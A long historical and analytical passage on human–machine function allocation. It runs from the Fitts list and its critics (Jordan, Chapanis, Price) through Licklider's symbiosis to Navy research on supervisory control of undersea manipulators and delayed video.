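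The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the target and the vehicle both move at a steady 3 metres a second. With k₁ = 2, the marker sits at zero when the vehicle is 2 × 3 = 6 metres behind, so the operator can do the assigned job perfectly while the vehicle stays in the wrong place. Verdi and colleagues thought that many quickened systems would need an extra circuit to correct this bias. Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status*, raised the related problem that a quickened display gives the operator no indication of the actual error, and evaluated a display that showed both quickened and status information. When engineers relieved the operator of estimating rates, they also removed the operator's knowledge of where the vehicle was.

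### Doubts from inside the field

Human factors specialists were complaining about allocation methods within ten years of the Fitts report. In 1961, Alan Swain and J. G. Wohl studied how far to automate equipment testing and checkout, and found no adequate systematic method for dividing such functions between people and machines. They thought this was probably the central problem of human factors engineering, and that a decade of research and practice had got no further than the 1951 list.

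Fitts himself was harsher. In a 1962 article on the functions of people in complex systems, he wrote that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that performs the function as well or better. An entry on the human side of the list therefore reflects a gap in psychologists' understanding rather than a lasting human strength. The next year, Nehemiah Jordan went further and rejected the comparison of people with machines altogether.

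Fitts's argument seems right about the list but slightly overstates what models make possible. Engineers may understand how a process works and still be unable to build it at a reasonable price. They can also build machines that do a job without copying the human method, such as an autopilot that holds a heading without any theory of how pilots do it. Still, both qualifications count against reading the list as a permanent division of labour.

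In 1965 Chapanis, who had written the original report with nine others, published a paper objecting that general comparisons leave out trade-offs such as cost. A machine that tracks slightly better than a person may not be worth its price, especially if the person already tracks well enough. He also argued that allocation depends partly on social, economic and political values. A government that wants to keep people in work, for instance, can reasonably choose a different arrangement from one facing a labour shortage, even with identical equipment. Because machines keep improving, designers also have to keep reconsidering their allocations.

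A designer can answer the objection about cost by including it in the scores, and the objection about changing technology by updating the scores, at least until the hardware is built. The objection about values is harder to answer because people disagree about what the scores should measure.

### From advice to contract requirement

None of this kept the comparison out of military contracts. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (1979), which contractors knew as MIL-H-46855B, replaced a version of May 1972 and applied to every branch of the department. A contractor had to run a human engineering effort as part of the overall engineering of the system. The work on allocation went roughly as follows:

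1. Work out what information the system must handle, without assuming any particular machine or any particular amount of human involvement.
2. Identify plausible roles for people, such as operator, maintainer, decision-maker or monitor.
3. For each information-processing function that a person might perform, estimate the workload, accuracy, rate and delay.
4. Make comparable estimates for equipment.
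5. Use both sets of estimates for a first allocation, and refine them as the design develops.

GEIA's *Human Engineering*, a later bulletin for the electronics industry, gives the same steps in almost the same words. They amount to applying the comparison rule on several scales instead of one. If the operator is more accurate but the equipment is faster, the contractor has to judge whether accuracy or speed matters more.

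The 1979 *Human Engineering Requirements* called for further analysis of some tasks already assigned to people: those in which human performance was critical, those that might involve unsafe practices, and those that offered a promising gain in efficiency. The contractor needed the purchasing agency's approval for this analysis.

Contractors could find methods in handbooks. DOD-HDBK-763, a 1987 guide to human engineering procedures, included a version of the Fitts list. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Guidelines* (1995) directed readers to that handbook for techniques. Another handbook, *MIL-HDBK-46855 Revision A* (1999), provided a "functions allocation screening worksheet". Under the 2011 standard, *MIL-STD-46855A*, designers identify the functions, then find the best allocation to personnel, hardware, software or a combination. They must also consider whether selection,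 training or a better procedure would raise the human score, and what that would cost. This improves on a simple comparison because it treats human ability as something the designer can partly change.

In a review for the Defense Department, BioTechnology, a Virginia consulting firm, examined the research literature and the histories of recent weapons purchases. Price and Pulliam, who worked there, reported that the firm could not find a single case in which designers had allocated functions systematically across a whole system, although regulations required it. They blamed the lack of a recognised method. Computer programs and simulations for the purpose had existed since the 1960s, but most either had never become usable tools or needed large collections of human performance data that nobody had assembled.

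The firm set a demanding target for its search, and contractors may well have used lists for parts of a system without recording it. Still, the search shows that putting a procedure in a contract had not been enough to make it ordinary practice.

Designers also had little feedback for improving their scores. Dieterly (1981), an Air Force major, wrote in *Automation in Organizations* that neither behavioural scientists nor engineers had adequately measured how a system's performance changes when functions move between people and equipment. One of his examples was the "Black Knight", an HH-53H rescue helicopter with a central computer, terrain-following radar and other added equipment. Crews could use it to fly rescues at night and in any weather, which the standard model could not do. But the additions also required mechanics to understand how every part worked, alone and with the others.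 A designer who scored only the functions performed in flight would have missed this new maintenance work.

### Price's decision space

Harold Price, also of BioTechnology, tried to correct the comparison. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) gave the most detailed account in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They pointed out that designers often treat allocation as one-dimensional, as if a machine must be good at whatever people are bad at. They instead plotted each function as a point on a plane, with how well a person would perform it on the horizontal axis and how well a machine would on the vertical axis, both running from unsatisfactory to excellent. The point's position suggests how to allocate the function.

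| Expected performance | What the designer does |
|---|---|
| Machine unacceptable, person acceptable | Give the function to a person |
| Person unacceptable, machine acceptable | Give the function to a machine |
| Both unacceptable | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Both acceptable, person substantially better | Give it to a person unless something else overrides |
| Both acceptable, machine substantially better | Give it to a machine unless something else overrides |
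| Both acceptable, little difference | Decide on cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

Three functions show how this works. People and machines both sort objects by size very well at low speed, so that function belongs near the top right corner, and the designer can choose whichever is cheaper or more popular with the staff. Closing a valve within a twentieth of a second of a signal belongs at the top left, because a machine can do it but no person can react that fast. Weighing many conflicting values belongs at the bottom left, because Pulliam and colleagues thought neither people nor machines were well suited to it.

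A simple comparison of person and machine cannot show whether either performs a function well. If both score 9 on one function and 2 on another, the difference is zero each time, but the first is an easy choice and the second suggests a problem with the design. A function's position on a plot of the two scores can also change over time. In the early days of aviation, piloting an aircraft would have been at the bottom left, where both scores are low.

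Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the axes, so the boundaries between regions have none either. Each axis combines many variables, and there was hardly any data on how well people perform mental tasks, so the points come from expert judgment. Pulliam and colleagues recommended a panel that included human factors specialists and design engineers, with experienced operators on the design team. They expected several hundred separate decisions in each round of design. If the panel could not agree quickly, its leader would decide.

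Members of a panel may not judge by the same scale. Dieterly cites an experiment by Topmiller in which engineering psychologists and design engineers used different subjective standards to judge how automated the same kind of checkout equipment was. Specialists who disagree about that could easily disagree about where to put a point on Price's diagram.

The diagram was one part of a longer procedure whose other parts are arguably more useful. As Price and Pulliam describe it, the team first assigns the functions that leave no real choice. A machine must do the work if regulations require it, if the surroundings would harm a person, or if the response has to be faster than a person can manage. A person must do it if the function involves developing strategy, detecting patterns or deciding what events mean. The team does this for the whole system, then for its subsystems, then for their parts,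 and makes a best choice for whatever is left.

The design team then treats the allocation as a hypothesis and tests it. They check the human functions against known human capacities and ask whether the person who has to do the resulting job would find it acceptable. If the allocation fails, they revise it. Testing the whole job catches some of the interactions that separate scores miss, such as when ten tasks are each reasonable but too much for one person together. All the cycles take place during design, however, so the allocation is still static when the system is in operation.

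Pulliam and colleagues also knew that automating one function can make a person worse at another. They describe an automatic device that holds the coolant level steady in part of a reactor. When a small leak begins, the device draws on the reserves to keep the level up, and the operators see nothing wrong. By the time an alarm sounds, the reserves are empty, and the operators' first response is to order more coolant from them. An operator controlling the level by hand would have noticed the growing demand. As a remedy, they proposed "cognitive support", equipment that gives operators the right information and makes them interact with it. This support is added in a separate step after the provisional allocation, and the human score on the diagram remains a single point that does not account for what the machine is doing elsewhere.

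### Why lists stayed in use

In 1997 Older and colleagues reviewed allocation methods, drawing on the opinions of practitioners who used them to design systems, and found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique, even though more elaborate methods existed. Opinions about use are limited evidence, since a designer who glances at a list at the start of a project and one who follows it throughout may both report using it. The review also could not establish that systems designed with a list worked any better.

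The finding is still believable, because a list takes minutes to read and gives a definite answer for each function, while the alternatives required performance data that did not exist or a panel to make hundreds of judgments. The search for a replacement has continued in the nuclear industry, where Price's method began. *Function Allocation Myths Process and Emerging Methods* (2025), a review from the Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the Fitts list and looks for allocation techniques suited to modern technology.

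## The complementarity argument

Twenty years before Price and the handbook writers hoped to compare people with machines more carefully, Nehemiah Jordan had argued that comparing them at all was a mistake. His paper appeared in the Journal of Applied Psychology in June 1963, and he later reprinted it in a book of essays, *Themes in Speculative Psychology* (Jordan, 1968). He began with Swain and Wohl's complaint about the lack of an allocation method, and asked why so much effort had failed.

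Jordan wrote that the facts in all the existing versions of the Fitts list "are all correct". He objected instead to comparability, the assumption that people and machines belong on a common scale. He wanted to replace it with complementarity, the view that people and machines differ in kind and that designers should make them support each other.

### From comparison to removal

The argument goes roughly like this:

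1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in the terms used for machines.
2. Engineers can in principle build a machine to do anything they can describe in those terms.
3. So wherever the comparison works, a machine could take the person's place, and a designer who applies it consistently will try to "design the man out of the system".
4. Yet automated systems still need people.
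5. The comparison must therefore miss what people contribute, and designers should treat people and machines as complementary.

Psychologists described a gunner following an aircraft with his sight as a servo with a certain delay and a typical error, so that he could be included in the same calculation as the motor. An engineer with that description can build a circuit that makes the same corrections with a shorter delay, and the comparison then favours the circuit. If psychologists describe the next part of the gunner's job equally well, a machine takes over that part too.

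Designers often start from the idea of doing without people. According to *Function Allocation Myths Process and Emerging Methods*, any allocation process rests on asking whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. Designers have to divide the work between people and machines only if either answer is no.

There is also good evidence that automated systems still need people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) quoted an observation by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. *Toward a Methodology for Man-Machine Function Allocation* (Wylie, Dick and Mackie, 1975), a study for two defence research agencies, reviewed attempts to automate surveillance systems. Several groups of engineers had tried different ways to automate certain crucial functions, without success.

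### Jordan's workplace and the systems he had in mind

In December 1960 Jordan was working in the Logistics Department of the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that did much of its work for the Air Force. Allocating tasks to people and machines was an ordinary part of the work there, and *Human factors in systems research* (1961), a RAND paper, puts it first in its list of techniques.

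Jordan opened his 1963 paper with a complaint about automatic equipment for testing and checking other equipment. He was probably also thinking of air defence. The subject terms in Agenda Bookshop's listing of his *Themes in Speculative Psychology* include air-defence crews, air-defence sites and Fitts lists. This is weak evidence, because the terms cover the whole book and do not connect the 1963 paper with any particular installation.

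*Some Thinking About 'System'* (Jordan, 1960), an earlier paper, helps explain how he could accept the list's facts and still reject its use. It argues that people see something as a system when they organise it into parts connected by some principle, so a system is not simply "out there" in the way a dog is. What people pick out depends partly on what interests them, and the rest becomes background. By this argument, calling the gunner a servo is one way of organising what he does. It picks out his delay and his errors, which he shares with a motor, and pushes everything else about him into the background. The description can therefore be a poor guide to what he is for even if every statement about his delay is true.

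### A job that motivates

Jordan described people as flexible but inconsistent, and machines as consistent but inflexible. A designer who accepts this asks how each can make up for what the other lacks, rather than which is better at a given function.

He also held that a job must motivate the person who does it. An operator's performance at tracking, unlike a computer's, depends on whether the operator finds the task worthwhile. This objection to the comparison rule is more practical than the one about describing people as machines, because a score taken from a fresh and attentive operator may be quite wrong for the same operator in a job that gives no reason to pay attention.

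Suppose the designers of the coastal radar station let a computer detect, track, identify and report aircraft, and leave the operator to deal only with emergencies, such as a failure of the tracking program. The comparison rule seems to support this design, because people improvise better than computers. Jordan's requirement counts against it, because between emergencies the operator has nothing to do and no reason to follow the traffic. Fitts and colleagues had warned about much the same job in 1951.

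A complementary design might have the computer keep the tracks and suggest identities, while the operator makes the identifications. The operator then uses the tracks all day and is more likely to notice when one goes wrong. But this has a price if the computer identifies ordinary aircraft better alone. Some invented figures show what is at stake:

| | Operator for emergencies only | Operator identifies aircraft |
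|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications per month | 60 | 120 |
| Emergencies per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the operator copes | 50% | 90% |

The complementary design produces 60 more wrong identifications a month and prevents 0.4 mishandled emergencies. It is worth having only if a mishandled emergency is more than 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 times as bad as an ordinary wrong identification. At an air-defence site it could well be, but the designer needs the numbers, and Jordan's principle does not supply them. The calculation is still a comparison, but between two ways of running the station rather than between a person and a machine.

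### Licklider's partnership

Three years before Jordan's paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) made his own list of the differences between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* and used it to argue for a partnership. In biology, symbiosis is a close dependence between two unlike organisms. Licklider's example was the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and that insect, which needs the tree for food. He hoped that people and computers would come to think together as closely, but said that no such partnership existed yet.

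Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", but with nervous systems that have many channels active at once. People are flexible and can change their own plans when new information arrives. Computers are very fast and accurate, but they can carry out only one or a few elementary operations at a time and are tied to a program written in advance. The 1951 list instead credited machines with doing many things at once. The two statements can both be true, because Licklider was describing the inner workings of brains and digital computers, while Fitts and colleagues were describing how many separate jobs a person or machine can handle. "Doing many things at once" is therefore too vague to use as a criterion for allocating functions.

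To find out how much time a partnership with computers might save, Licklider also kept records of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, for example, the experimenters had all measured the noise differently. He spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. The study was weak, as he more or less admitted, because it covered only one psychologist, who stopped keeping full records when the record-keeping began to take over. He still drew from it a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the calculating, searching and plotting in between.

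Much of this came from air defence. In the early 1950s Licklider had helped set up a group to work on displays and controls at Lincoln Laboratory, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's air-defence laboratory. About half its members were experimental psychologists and half electrical engineers. The laboratory's work fed into SAGE, the Semiautomatic Ground Environment. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes SAGE as a program that gathered data from a network of radar stations and processed it at large direction centres, where digital computers assisted human operators.

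Licklider used SAGE as evidence that a computer could already suggest courses of action to people. He also took several other things from military computing:

- **A warning about leftover jobs.** In some large computer-centred systems, he wrote, the operators were mainly responsible for functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and said that they had started out to be fully automatic and fallen short. He did not count them as partnerships.
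- **The need for speed.** He imagined directing a battle with the computing service of the time. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets 20 feet of printed numbers next week, long after the battle is over. A military commander might have only ten minutes for a critical decision.
- **Better displays and controls.** He pointed to Lincoln Laboratory's work on displays, and thought computers might have to understand speech because nobody could take a commander away from his work to teach him to type.

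Licklider gave people the job of handling very rare events. He observed that many unlikely events can add up to a probability much too large to ignore. If a system faces 1,000 independent kinds of surprise, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any day, at least one will occur on about one day in ten. But the person in his human-computer partnership works on the problem the rest of the time, unlike the radar operator whose only job is to handle emergencies.

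Licklider acknowledged that the Behavioral Sciences Division of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had largely supported the background work. He later directed public money himself, at an office of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. His 1960 paper had called for time-sharing, which lets many users work with one expensive computer at once. According to *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), eight of the first nine organisations that the office funded in 1963 were doing work related to time-sharing.

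Licklider's paper is awkward for Jordan's argument. It describes people in engineers' language, as devices with noise and bandwidth, and compares them with computers point by point, yet it proposes a partnership rather than the person's removal. Comparing people with machines evidently doesn't force a designer to remove the people.

The two men also disagreed about how long the partnership would last. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of the tasks then considered uniquely human. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Jordan's book, by contrast, has a chapter called "Why we cannot build 'thinking machines'".

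### Replies to the paradox

Fitts had stated the same paradox in his 1962 article, but he and Jordan drew different conclusions from it. Where engineers could not yet build a machine to do a job, Fitts saw a gap in psychologists' knowledge, while Jordan saw a sign that people and machines differ in kind. The failure to build the machine is consistent with either view. So are the ratings that Wylie and colleagues gave to surveillance tasks, from 1 to 9 according to how much they needed an operator. A high rating meant that a task almost certainly needed an operator "at this time", because earlier attempts to automate it had run into extreme difficulty or because the researchers foresaw trouble.

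De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox does not apply to Fitts and colleagues, who assigned induction, judgment and improvisation to people when nobody could describe those abilities mechanically. The 1951 authors therefore cannot have thought that every human ability had to be put in machine terms before anyone could compare it. This seems right as an account of what they did, but it offers people less protection from replacement by machines than it appears to, because the authors' only evidence on induction was that no one had yet built a machine capable of it.

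Another reply is that people and machines are complementary, but a designer still needs to know what to do about it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people oversee automatic equipment, wrote in 2004 that nobody had yet worked out what human–machine cooperation means in useful terms. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of complementarity give no guidance on whether to automate a given function, and are hard to test because they make so few definite predictions. At the radar station, for example, the computer could track while the operator identifies, or the operator could track while the computer suggests identities. People and machines support each other in both arrangements, so a designer cannot use complementarity to choose between them, but could at least use the comparison rule.

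Jordan's requirement that a job motivate the person does, however, rule out designs in which the operator waits for emergencies, which the comparison rule would allow. Jordan's requirement works better for rejecting designs than for producing them.

### The premise about description

Most of the argument depends on the claim that comparing people with machines means describing people in machine terms. "Describing" here could mean measuring how well a person does a job or writing down how the person does it.

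The comparison rule requires only measurements of performance. Fitts and colleagues could report how thin a wire the eye can detect without knowing how the brain detects it. An engineer could not build a replacement from such a measurement, so it does not imply that people can be designed out. A full model of the process might well be enough to build one, but the comparison rule doesn't require such a model. Jordan's paradox works only if "describe" means measuring in the premise about comparison and modelling in the premise about building.

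The fact that systems still need people is also weak evidence that people and machines differ in kind. A machine that engineers could build in principle may be too expensive or decades away. Engineers may also have promised too much, which Chapanis suspected in 1965 was a common reason finished systems fell short. Jordan's more modest point still holds: scores for separate functions leave out things that affect how people work, above all motivation.

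Jordan's premise was that engineers can build whatever they can describe. People who take comfort from the paradox usually rely on the reverse, that engineers can build only what they can describe. Learning systems are a counterexample to this second assumption, because their designers specify how the system should adjust itself to examples and need not know how people do the job. Licklider noticed a similar possibility in 1960, when he reported that quite a few speech recognition researchers felt sophisticated programs would do well without much knowledge of speech itself.

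If machines can acquire abilities that nobody has described, an ability does not remain unique to people just because psychologists cannot explain it. Designers have to test both the machine and the person, and test them again when the machine changes. This weakens the case for any fixed list and the claim that some abilities will always belong only to people. It weakens complementarity less as a design principle, because that principle can rest on people and machines making different mistakes.

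Suppose a computer misses 5 in every 100 aircraft and an operator misses 10. The comparison rule gives detection to the computer. But if their misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 200, because the operator catches nine-tenths of the aircraft that the computer misses. If the operator misses every aircraft that the computer misses, the operator detects nothing extra. Designers can measure this overlap, which gives complementarity some of the definite content that Sheridan found lacking. They would also have to count the operator's false alarms and make sure that the operator keeps looking at the radar instead of copying the computer, which depends partly on whether the job gives the operator any reason to look.

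## Supervisory control and the Navy's undersea research

The principle that people and machines should support each other does not specify what each should do from one minute to the next. One answer is supervisory control, in which a person instructs and oversees a computer that closes the control loop itself. The wartime gunner corrected his own aiming errors, but a supervisor sets the goal and leaves such corrections to the computer.

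The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict definition, under which the computer must act on new information from its own sensors, and a broader one. The broader definition includes a computer that turns commands into detailed actions without checking the results, or that condenses a mass of data into one display. The person may not be able to tell which kind of system they are using, because everything passes through the computer either way.

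| Arrangement | Who corrects errors from moment to moment | What the person does during the job |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The person, at the machine | Steers continuously |
| Direct remote control | The person, from a distance | Steers continuously over a cable or other link |
| Supervisory control | A computer | Gives instructions, watches and steps in when necessary |
| Full autonomy | A computer | Nothing |

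Control is supervisory when a machine closes the control loop under a person's direction, whether that person is nearby or remote. A pilot who sets an autopilot is supervising from inside the aircraft, while someone on a ship who steers an underwater arm with a joystick is controlling it manually from a distance.

### Five jobs and one valve

William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed supervisory control in 1967. Brooks and Sheridan wrote in *Superman*, a 1979 report on controlling mechanical arms, that supervisory control was originally meant to deal with time delays in deep space. Continuous steering from Earth is impractical when a signal takes seconds or minutes to arrive.

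Suppose that an operator on a ship has to close a valve on the seabed, using an arm on an unmanned vehicle. The supervisor has five jobs:

1. **Plan.** The operator decides which valve to close, how to approach it and how much force the arm may use.
2. **Teach.** The operator moves the mechanical hand onto the valve handle and selects a stored routine: grip, turn, let go, turn back and repeat until the resistance shows that the valve is shut.
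3. **Monitor.** The operator watches the picture and the computer's reports, and makes small adjustments.
4. **Intervene.** If the hand slips or the handle jams, the operator stops the routine and either works the arm directly or gives a new instruction.
5. **Learn.** If the handle was stiffer than expected, the operator changes the routine before the next valve.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe these jobs as a cycle with three loops. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting at short intervals, returns from intervening to giving new instructions at longer intervals, and returns from learning to planning at the longest intervals. In between, the computer carries out the movements without a separate command for each one.

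### Ten seconds behind the vehicle

Most unmanned underwater vehicles of the 1970s were connected to a cable, which carried power and pictures but also caused drag and could tangle. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, because seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a command takes about one second to reach a vehicle 1,500 metres away, and the first sign of a response takes another second to come back.

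A sound link also carries very little data. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, worked through the case of a coarse picture of 80,000 bits and a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, so that each picture takes 8 seconds to send. Let T be the travel time in one direction and S the time needed to send a picture. The operator sees the picture T + S seconds after the camera took it, and the operator's response takes another T seconds to reach the vehicle. The total delay is

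2T + S = (2 × 1) + 8 = 10 seconds

A test vehicle that the Navy was using had a measured speed of 1.8 knots, so it travelled about 9 metres in 10 seconds. An operator who steers continuously is correcting an error that is 10 seconds old, and will overshoot for the same reason the gunner did. The safe method is to make a short move, wait for a new picture and look at it before moving again.

In a hypothetical example, closing the valve by hand takes 30 separate moves, and the operator waits 10 seconds after each, for a total of five minutes. A supervisor who needs three moves to place the hand and one command for the rest waits four times, or 40 seconds. Sound takes just as long to travel under supervisory control, but the operator waits for it fewer times because the computer on the vehicle can sense and respond on the spot.

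### What the Navy wanted

In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. In an account that Brooks and Sheridan quote, the crewed submersible *Alvin* became entangled during the search and had some trouble getting loose. The remotely controlled vehicle CURV then attached the lines and raised the bomb. Unmanned vehicles could do dangerous work without risking a crew, but they were slow. Brooks and Sheridan wrote that divers were on average four times as fast as crewed or uncrewed vehicles with mechanical arms.

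The engineering psychology office of the Office of Naval Research sponsored research on the problem at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, which Sheridan led. The office also had a contract with Perceptronics, a California company where Chu, Crooks and Freedy developed a command language for supervising mechanical arms (*Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*, 1980). It commissioned Pepper and Cole's study of the operator's displays, *Display System Variables Affecting Operator Performance in Undersea Vehicles and Work Systems* (1978). Pepper worked at the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, which was developing unmanned vehicles.

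One of the centre's vehicles swam without a cable. Bosse and Heckman (1980), in *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible*, describe it as 9 feet long, about 400 pounds in air and able to dive to 2,000 feet for up to an hour. The operator chose a route, such as a set of parallel search lines, at a surface computer before the launch crew disconnected the vehicle. An onboard computer then compared the vehicle's heading and depth with the plan and adjusted the motors.

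The Navy wanted to use this vehicle to test supervisory control and other techniques for search, recovery and rescue at sea. The US Geological Survey funded the vehicle because it wanted a cheaper way to inspect offshore pipelines and oil structures, and the Navy centre's own exploratory programme funded the arm. By October 1980 engineers had tested the arm in the laboratory, where it could handle an 8-pound load in water, and Bosse and Heckman recommended trying it on the vehicle.

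The designers wanted a machine that could take over routine functions and jobs such as holding position, which automatic control does more easily, and otherwise leave the operator free to steer.

### How poor a picture an operator can use

At MIT, Ranadivé (1979), in *Video Resolution, Frame Rate and Grayscale Tradeoffs Under Limited Bandwidth*, measured how much picture quality an operator could do without. The transmission rate is a product:

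bits per second = pixels per frame × bits per pixel × frames per second

Ordinary television at the time, with 512 × 512 pixels, 4 bits of grey per pixel and 30 frames a second, needed over 30 million bits a second. Ranadivé put the capacity of sound links at 3,000 bits a second over long distances and 30,000 over short ones.

Two people, each with about ten hours of training on the picture system, worked a mechanical arm that copied the movements of a second arm they held. They could not feel the forces on the mechanical arm. One task was to unscrew a nut, and the other was to place a cork on numbered squares in a changing order. With the best picture available, of 128 × 128 pixels, 4 bits of grey and 28 frames a second, each person averaged 28 seconds on each task. Ranadivé then reduced the resolution, grey levels and frame rate in turn. Halving the frame rate to 14 made no difference,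 but at 3 frames a second unscrewing the nut took one person 51 seconds and the other 56. At very low frame rates they had to move the arm, then wait and look.

Ranadivé concluded that 50,000 bits a second was satisfactory for these tasks, which must have meant only that the operators could finish them, because they worked slowly. The nearest setting with full resolution used about 56,000 bits a second, nearly twice the capacity that Ranadivé gave for sound links at short range. At that setting, the operators took 110 and 120 seconds to remove the nut and 89 and 94 seconds to place the cork, three to four times as long as with the best picture.

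The experiment also allows a comparison of ways to save data. Each change below cuts the transmission rate to a quarter, about 459,000 bits a second. Performance is the 28-second baseline divided by the time taken, averaged over the two tasks.

| Change | Performance |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels instead of 128 × 128 | 86–88% |
| 7 frames a second instead of 28 | about 80%, by Ranadivé's estimate |
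| 1 bit of grey instead of 4 | 65–74% |

Ranadivé concluded that operators could tolerate larger cuts in frame rate and grey levels than in resolution. But the comparison behind this treated a picture of 32 × 32 pixels as needing the same transmission rate as the other two pictures, when it needs only a quarter as much. At equal rates, reducing the number of pixels did the least harm. Ranadivé's conclusion holds for deeper cuts, because below 64 × 64 pixels the lines around the squares were no longer visible and neither person could do the cork task at all. With two people and two tasks, the exact percentages do not mean much, but the results suggest that a designer has to know what the operator needs to see before deciding what to leave out.

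### Predicting where the vehicle is

Verplank kept the slow picture but added a symbol to show where the vehicle had probably moved since the camera took it. A computer on the ship calculated the symbol's position from the operator's commands, using a simple model of how the vehicle responded. The symbol moved as soon as the operator moved the control, so the operator could steer without waiting for the next picture.

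In a simulation, the operator had to steer along two ridges with the 10-second delay in the example above. Without the symbol, the operator could keep track of a ridge only at an extremely slow speed, and needed about five minutes and 40 pictures to cover one ridge, which was half the course. With the symbol, the whole course took three minutes and 23 pictures. Verplank also let the operator ask for a picture instead of receiving one every 8 seconds. This cut the number of pictures to between a third and a half, but the time stayed about the same.

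Verplank called the results preliminary. The simulation had no currents to push the vehicle away from its predicted position, and it covered only one set of delays. In the sea, the symbol would be only as accurate as the computer's model.

Like Birmingham and Taylor's quickened displays, the predictor reduces how much the operator has to anticipate. But a quickened display hides the true error, whereas the predictor leaves the last real picture on the screen, and the operator can see whether a prediction was wrong when the next picture arrives. The predictor is still an aid to manual control, because the operator does all the steering.

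### SUPERMAN against manual control

SUPERMAN, a system Thurston Brooks built at MIT, let a computer do some of the work of moving the arm. MIT's Sea Grant programme paid for the equipment and software, and the Office of Naval Research paid for the experiments on performance. An operator could teach the computer a movement by demonstrating it or pressing command buttons. To use the movement somewhere else, the operator placed the arm's hand at the new starting point and told the computer to begin.

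Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared this with four kinds of manual control:

- switches that moved each joint at a fixed speed
- a joystick that varied the speed
- a master arm whose position the working arm copied
- the same master arm with force feedback, so that the operator could feel what the working arm touched

The six tasks were taking a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting samples into buckets, opening or closing a valve and digging with a shovel. Seven people took part in a total of 680 runs. One had over 200 hours of practice, four had about 20 hours each and two had three hours each. All seven watched the arm on television, and the experimenters told them to give equal weight to speed and quality.

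Supervisory control was faster than switches, the joystick and the master arm without force feedback. The master arm with force feedback was slightly faster than supervisory control, but its users made more errors. Brooks and Sheridan thought that the computer lost time calculating, and that people blended their movements more smoothly than it did.

They divided the time for a supervised task into two parts:

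task time = time for the person to set it up + time for the computer to carry it out

The second part was the same whichever manual control the operator used for setting up, but the first part varied a lot from task to task. The tool rack had a fixed position relative to the arm, so for the two tool tasks the operator only had to press a button. The nut and the valve could be anywhere, so the operator first had to find them and line up the hand. The computer therefore saved the most time over manual control on the tool tasks, whose layout the designers could specify in advance.

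Several details limit what the experiment can prove. Brooks, who designed the system, was the most experienced subject and the only one to do the valve and digging tasks. The experiment also had no time delay and no limit on the picture. Brooks and Sheridan predicted that supervisory control would show a larger advantage with a delay or a limited picture, but they had not yet tested this. Their prediction seems reasonable, because a delay adds waiting to every manual movement. The experiment showed that supervisory control could help in a laboratory even without the delay that Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed it to address, but it did not answer the Navy's main question.

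The computer also introduced a new kind of mistake, in which operators sorting samples sometimes pressed the wrong button and the arm delivered the sample to the wrong bucket. During the manual runs, operators complained of tiredness and boredom and needed rests. The experimenters noticed neither problem in the supervised trials, though they ran them one after another. Brooks and Sheridan had not planned this comparison, and it does not show that supervision stays interesting over a whole shift, since these operators had something to do every few minutes.

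### Automating what is predictable

The general argument behind this work appears in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page review that the MIT laboratory wrote under its Navy contract. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. The review surveyed the vehicles, tasks, equipment, software and operator performance, and set out the research the field still needed. It also related the operator's job to the degree of automation and the demands of the task, and included a ten-level table of ways to divide decisions between person and computer.

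Sheridan's group reasoned that ordinary automatic machines could do the undersea jobs that are the same every time, but that nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do the many varied jobs on its own. The group therefore favored adding modest computer help to remotely controlled machines and keeping people for planning and higher decisions. It expected computers to take over more of the work in the long run, but thought this would make the remaining human work more demanding.

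Predictability was thus the main test for what to automate first. Brooks and Sheridan plotted it against the degree of automation. They assigned full automation to tasks that designers can specify completely, manual control to unpredictable tasks, and supervisory control to those in between. They quote Sheridan's summary of the principle, "We automate what we understand and can predict", and his hope that the supervisor will take care of the rest.

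This differs from the comparison rule. A person might be quite good at turning a valve handle, but once the hand is in place the turning is predictable, so the computer can do it. The division can also change, because a job that is unpredictable when an operator first does it becomes a stored routine after the operator has taught it to the computer.
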